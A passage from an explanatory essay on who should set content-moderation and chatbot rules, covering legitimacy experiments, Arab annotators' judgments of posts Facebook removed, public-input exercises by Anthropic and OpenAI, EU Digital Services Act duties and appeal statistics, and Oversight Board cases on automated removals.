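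Suppose 30% of readers feel as strongly as possible that the election comment should be removed, and 70% feel as strongly that it should stay. By the estimate, leaving it up would give an average score about 3.0 points higher than removing it, which is more than the site could gain by replacing an algorithm with experts. A site that wanted only to maximise acceptance would side with the majority nearly every time.

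The experiment also covered only rule enforcement. People who trust experts to apply a rule may not want the same experts to choose *A* and *B*.

### Asking people to suppose they disagree

The test of an authority is whether people accept decisions they dislike. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with a decision about whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". Under that assumption, each participant rated 20 hypothetical decision-makers on a seven-point scale in the summer of 2023.

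| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty laypeople from a representative pool, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.2 |

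Experts were again rated higher than a basic jury, but the last row shows that the jury's design matters. More members, a test of news knowledge and discussion each raised the jury's rating, and together they closed the gap with subject experts who don't discuss the case. Increasing a jury from 30 to 3,000 members did not raise it further, which is useful for a site that can't afford large panels.

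Users were no more accepting of decisions made by the head of the company than of decisions made by a coin flip. This suggests that users' acceptance is a poor argument for leaving such decisions to an executive. It doesn't refute the publisher's claim to decide, since many people may object to one powerful person deciding and still accept a company's moderation team.

Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats did the opposite, and independents rated them about equally. A platform that followed these results would still have to decide whose preference counts. And because participants saw no posts, we don't know whether they would have been as tolerant of a decision that angered them.

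### Why acceptance doesn't create a right to decide

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's acceptance of an authority. Normative legitimacy, as Pan and colleagues explain, is a justification of power. A survey can measure whether people accept an authority without establishing that its power is justified.

In their experiment, the expert panel that scored so well didn't exist, and participants learned this only at the end. A company could win the same approval by inventing a panel, or by appointing one that always did what the company wanted, but neither would give it any right to decide.

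Conversely, if a fair body removes the election comment because the same voters have suffered months of abuse, the 70% may be annoyed and rate the body poorly. Their annoyance is a reason to explain the decision better, but it doesn't make the decision unjustified.

Acceptance still matters. Pan and colleagues cite research on Bush v. Gore, the US Supreme Court decision that settled the contested 2000 presidential election, which found that people complied quickly and the court's standing hardly suffered. Acceptance can also be evidence of consent, provided people know what they are accepting and could refuse it. A reader who has never heard of the 0.167 threshold hasn't consented to it in any strong sense, even if they are happy with the site.

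### Arabic posts that Facebook removed

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring posts that supported Palestinians. Some gave its app one-star ratings, and the app's average rating in Google's app store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Others wrote Arabic without the dots that distinguish its letters, so that software couldn't read their posts.

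For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users to send in posts Facebook had deleted. They kept 448 posts, 82% of them about the conflict, and recruited 106 Arab annotators through a crowdsourcing company. Ten annotators judged each post twice, first against Facebook's Community Standards and then by their own opinion. The annotators didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them.

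| | Against the standards | Own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments in favour of keeping the post | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Posts that at least seven of ten would keep | 53% | 62% |
| Posts that at least seven of ten would remove | 33% | 16% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

As in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people agreed more when they applied a written rule than when they gave their own view. The annotators also found violations on their own side of the conflict, and most judged that posts attacking Jews, Indians or Arab atheists broke the standards. They disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts that supported Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups.

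The evidence doesn't fully support Magdy and colleagues' conclusion that Facebook misapplied its standards to most of the posts they collected. The annotators read short translated definitions, and Facebook's moderators may have had more detailed instructions. The sample also doesn't show how often Facebook wrongly removes Arabic posts in general. The researchers advertised the study on one author's Facebook page during the protest, and 93% of those who sent in posts called Facebook highly biased. People who felt Facebook had treated them fairly had little reason to take part.

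The study also had no comparison group. Magdy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Arab users read the standards differently from others, or whether users everywhere would disagree with Facebook. The study does support the narrower conclusion that when Arab readers applied Facebook's published standards to these posts, they often reached a different verdict from the company.

One of the deleted posts asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the ten annotators thought it broke the standards, which ban praise for people involved in terrorism. Facebook may have read the prayer as praise, while the annotators probably saw an ordinary expression of mourning. Someone has to decide which organisations count as terrorist and whether a prayer counts as praise. Israeli raters might have answered differently from Arab ones, and measuring both groups'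 answers wouldn't show which answers should set a rule that applies to both groups.

The ratings don't determine the threshold either. When giving their own opinion, annotators favoured removal in 28.8% of judgments, almost the same as the share of objections to the election comment. The decision on a post with that share would again depend on the costs. Even if Facebook had let these annotators supply every rating, its choice of costs could still have overridden most of them.

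Meta published an independent review of its conduct during the fighting. The review made 21 recommendations. According to Magdy and colleagues, Meta promised to carry out ten, carry out four in part and assess whether the rest were feasible. The reviewers had influence, but Meta decided how much of their advice to follow.

### Rules drawn from the public

AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules.

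Anthropic's researchers decided which proposals were suitable and how to turn them into instructions. They favoured rules that had support across groups with different opinions. This keeps a majority from dictating to a minority, but it leaves out the questions on which the groups disagree. The company kept the decision about what to adopt, and later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

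OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later gave a fuller account, describing a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

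OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices, but didn't comment on the Model Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and researchers looked for the largest differences between its rankings and the participants'.

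The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed about half the time. OpenAI also warns that the model had already learned from human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of the document. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

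OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed some things the language model missed, including that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody checked whether they wanted these rules.

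OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite considerable support among participants, and put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

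OpenAI had a serious reason for the refusal. A participant who ranks single answers sees one person getting help with a political message, but can't see the effect of millions of such messages aimed at individual voters. This argument appeals to good outcomes, and it may well be correct. But participants got their way only where the company agreed with them, so we can't tell from that record whether they had any authority at all.

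OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". "Control" overstates what the participants received, which was influence, because the company can decline their advice. The process was also designed around preferences that participants shared. OpenAI leaves disagreement among them to future research and accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone. The exercise was therefore least able to decide cases like the request for the election comment, on which people split 30 to 70.

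A company could give up some control without accepting every risk. For requests to write political insults, it could promise to adopt whatever cost ratio *A*/*B* a representative panel chooses between 1 and 9 (a threshold between 0.5 and 0.1). If the panel chose a ratio above 7/3, the model would refuse to write the election comment, and if it chose a lower one, the model would write it. The company would still set the limits and design the panel, but it would have to follow a decision it might not like.

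## Reasons, appeals and checks on automated decisions

Even if a representative panel chose how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake, the author of the election comment might still want to know why it disappeared and how to challenge the decision. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives them some legal rights to both. It leaves companies largely free to write their own rules for lawful content, but regulates how they explain and apply those rules.

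The duties depend on the kind of service. Intermediary services carry, store or search other people's information. A hosting service stores it at a user's request, and an online platform also spreads it to the public.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Describe moderation rules and tools, and enforce the rules with due regard to users' rights |
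| 15 | Intermediary services, except small firms | Report at least yearly on moderation, including automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate |
| 17 | Hosting services | Give reasons for restricting a post or account |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | Offer free complaints for at least six months, not decided by automation alone |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | Engage with certified outside dispute bodies |

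The exemptions for small firms don't apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large.

The author's rights therefore depend on where the comment appears. A large social network would have to give the author reasons, an internal appeal and access to an outside dispute body. According to the Act's preamble, a newspaper's comment section may be a minor feature of its journalism and so not an online platform, in which case the news site would only have to give reasons.

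### What a company has to disclose

Under Article 14, the site's terms must cover "algorithmic decision-making and human review" in clear and unambiguous language. The site could probably comply by writing that software removes insulting comments and that moderators check some of them. The article does not expressly require it to publish a threshold of 0.167.

Article 14 also requires companies to enforce their rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Of the five duties, this one comes closest to regulating the threshold. A comment's author could argue that removing it is disproportionate when 70% of raters accept it, and the site could reply that the harm to the other 30% justifies the removal. The article doesn't settle the argument, because it gives no ratio for weighing the harm of removing a comment against the harm of leaving it up.

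Article 17 is more specific and requires a site to explain a removal to the comment's author by the time it takes effect, if the site has the author's contact details. The explanation must cover the facts the site relied on, which rule the comment broke and why, whether software detected the comment or helped decide, and how to challenge the decision. The site must also explain demotions and other limits on visibility, so hiding a comment behind a click would probably need an explanation too. The site doesn't owe this explanation to readers who object when it leaves a comment up, but it must tell anyone who reports a post as illegal what it decided.

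The error rates that Article 15 requires are harder to interpret. In the invented batch of 10,000 comments, a threshold of 0.167 blocked 1,000 comments, 600 of them harmless, and missed 450 violations. The site could truthfully report that 60% of its removals were wrong, that it removed 6.6% of harmless comments, or that 10.5% of all its decisions were wrong. The article doesn't specify which figure to publish, though it lets the Commission set templates for the reports. Where raters disagree because of their values, the site first has to decide what counts as an error.

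### Complaints and outside disputes

Software may make the first decision alone, but if a post's author complains to the platform, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint. Supervision is a weak requirement, because a moderator could approve a long list of the software's recommendations without reading the posts.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Removing one comment would rarely have such effects, but closing an account that someone earns a living from might. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a moderation decision might still count as solely automated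 if a human moderator nearly always follows the automated judge's score, though the case concerned credit.

An author who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement, and the author can still go to court. The body can find that the platform misapplied its rule against insults, but it can't set a different cost ratio for future comments.

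### Whether these duties reach a chatbot's refusal

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. The general duties of search engines already applied to it. By January 2027, OpenAI must also assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being.

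The designation gives a user no clear right to an explanation when the model refuses to write the election comment. Articles 14 and 15 cover search engines, but Article 17 covers hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21 online platforms. The Act defines content moderation as action against information that users provide, whereas a refusal withholds text that the model would have written. A user could reply that the prompt is information they provided and that a guard model blocked it. Even if that argument succeeded, only the general duties in Articles 14 and 15 to describe the rules and report on their enforcement would apply.

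OpenAI also stores users' conversations, so part of ChatGPT might count as a hosting service. Article 17 could then apply if the company deleted a conversation or suspended an account, but it would still be a poor fit for a refusal to generate text. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature* notes a similar gap in advertising, where limits on using sensitive personal data for targeting may not apply to ChatGPT because it isn't classed as a platform.

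It's also unclear how far the new risk duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its user base, and that many chats involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. On that reading, OpenAI might have to study whether wrongful refusals restrict users' freedom of expression, but it still wouldn't have to answer the person it refused. In late 2026, someone who posts the election comment on a social network therefore has much stronger rights than someone who asks a chatbot to write it.

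### American and British law

American law protects a platform's moderation choices more than an author's interest in challenging them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts and required them to explain individual removals. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of what the laws covered. But the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it curates other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state can't interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. A state would therefore struggle to order a platform to use a threshold of 0.5 for political insults. It might still be able to require reasons for removals if that didn't unduly burden the platform's expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether the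 same protection applies if a platform's owners leave it to an AI tool to decide what is hateful. On that reasoning, a platform that chose the threshold and how much weight to give each kind of error would have a better claim to protection than one that left both to a model.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 concentrates on illegal content and content harmful to children. A service must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. An objection share of 0.3 isn't evidence of an offence or a defence, so the site would normally judge the election comment under its own rules. Services must consider freedom of expression and let users complain about removals and about detection software used in ways the service's terms don't describe. The Act doesn't itself create outside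 dispute bodies like those in the EU, but ministers can require some services to offer an outside dispute procedure.

### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports the main European figures. A document published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, gives earlier figures on removals by Meta and TikTok.

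| Appeals | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To platforms' internal systems | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Against removals by Meta and TikTok | Second half of 2024 | Over 16 million | Almost 35% |
| To outside bodies about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

Reviewing 165 million appeals over two years at one minute each would take about 720 full-time reviewers. There is roughly one outside dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals, although the periods and platforms don't match exactly.

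The Commission presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success for the law, but some would have happened anyway because companies such as Meta already allowed appeals. The Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so those terms matter far more in daily moderation than the law on illegal content.

The Commission's announcement doesn't include the share of decisions that software made alone. A single figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because software can detect a post and leave the decision to a person, and a few platforms can dominate the total. If one platform automatically removes nine million spam posts while moderators at another decide on a million insults, 90% of all decisions are automatic even though people make every decision about insults.

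### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

The 35% figure covers only moderation decisions that somebody challenged, and most people never appeal. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* nevertheless took it to mean that more than a third of the platforms' moderation decisions were unjustified.

Suppose a fraction *m* of removals are mistakes. A fraction *u* of the wronged authors appeal, as does a fraction *v* of the others, and reviewers always reach the right answer. The reversal rate is then

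*mu* / (*mu* + (1 − *m*)*v*).

Three invented sites show how little this reveals about *m*.

| Removals that were mistakes | Wronged authors who appeal | Other authors who appeal | Appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| 35% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 33% |

The last site makes ten times as many mistakes as the first, but has a slightly lower reversal rate because its wronged authors seldom appeal. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the site wrongly allowed and nobody reported.

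A reversal doesn't always correct a mistake, either. If the site removes the election comment under its threshold of 0.167 and the author appeals to a moderator who judges like a randomly chosen rater, there is a 70% chance the moderator will restore it. The software may have applied the site's rule correctly, and the moderator may just have weighed the insult differently.

The outside bodies' higher reversal rate is also hard to compare with the platforms' own. Some of their cases have already failed an internal appeal, and only determined users go that far. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute Settlements* reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has sometimes ruled for users by default because a platform didn't supply the disputed content. Such rulings don't show whether the original decision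 was right. The Commission aims to finish an evaluation covering complaint handling and outside disputes by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

To estimate its error rate, a site has to check a random sample of all its decisions, including posts it allowed. If careful reviewers examine 1,000 removals without seeing the original verdict and find 50 mistakes, the error rate for removals is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. For contested comments, the site should also report how often the reviewers disagreed with each other.

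### What the Oversight Board found about automated removals

Meta's Oversight Board recommended audits of this kind in January 2021. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed them in posts raising awareness of the disease. The board wanted Meta to check a representative sample of automated removals, tell users when automation was responsible, and let them appeal to a person. Meta restored the post and later improved its detection of text about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

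Automation can repeat a person's mistake. In another case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that Meta's software removes automatically. By the time the board ruled in 2022, 215 people had appealed and 98% had won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the board took up the case. The board recommended that Meta reconsider banked images that attract many successful appeals.

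The board addressed confidence thresholds in December 2023. After the Hamas attack on Israel that October, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its software needed before removing several kinds of content from the region. In terms of the cost formula, it gave missed violations more weight. The software then removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Article 20 wouldn't allow a platform to decide a complaint by software alone.

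The board found that the lower thresholds had made Meta more likely to remove valuable posts about the war. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the board selected the case, but by 11 December it hadn't returned the thresholds to their earlier level.

In April 2025, after Meta had raised its thresholds worldwide, the Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing its changes hastily. It recommended that Meta assess whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries in crisis. The board was asking Meta to examine who is affected by the errors whether thresholds rise or fall, but it didn't prescribe a specific threshold.

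### A useful record of a contested decision

An appeal works better if the reviewer can see how the original decision was made. The table shows an invented record from a site that automatically removed the election comment.

| Entry | Election comment | Required by the Digital Services Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and explanation | Insults a party's voters | Yes, in the reasons given to the author |
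| Score | Predicted *p* = 0.30, with the judge's version | Not expressly |
| Rater pool | 100 readers giving their own views, including 20 insulted voters | No |
| Threshold | 0.167, from costs of 5 and 1 | Not expressly |
| Author of the threshold | The site's editors, with the date | No |
| Route | Automatic removal without a moderator | Partly: any use of automation |
| Result of an appeal | Restored or not, and why | Yes, for platforms covered by Article 20 |

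Article 17 requires the "facts and circumstances relied on", so an author could argue that the score belongs in the explanation. But the article doesn't mention scores, and a site could reply that the rule and the words of the comment are enough. Neither the British Act nor any general federal law in the United States requires a record like this for each decision.

Online platforms, except small firms, must also send their reasons, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the database's fields match the information Article 17 requires. Researchers can therefore learn whether a platform reported using automation, but not which threshold it applied.

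With the full record, the author could direct a complaint to the right place. If the judge misread the comment, the site can ask real raters. If the rater pool left out an important group, the site can collect more ratings. If the author thinks that insults to voters don't justify a cost ratio of 5, only the people who set the ratio can usefully answer. A moderator who quietly applies a different ratio makes the site less consistent.

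Publishing every threshold would help people evade the rules, because someone could reword an insult until its score fell to 0.16. A site could show authors the score and the reason but give exact thresholds only to auditors and dispute bodies. It should also describe the rater pool without identifying the raters.

A chatbot's developer could keep similar records of refusals by a guard model. When the main model refuses without a score, the developer can still log its version, the policy it was trained on and the reason it gave. That reason may not have caused the refusal, so a reviewer should also test whether the model answers similar requests.

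Recording why each appeal succeeded would make reversal rates more informative. If 100 appeals led to 35 reversals, the site could report that 10 corrected a misreading, 5 took account of missing context and 20 came from moderators who weighed the harm differently. Better software might prevent the misreadings, but the site can reduce the disagreements about harm only by agreeing on a standard with its moderators.
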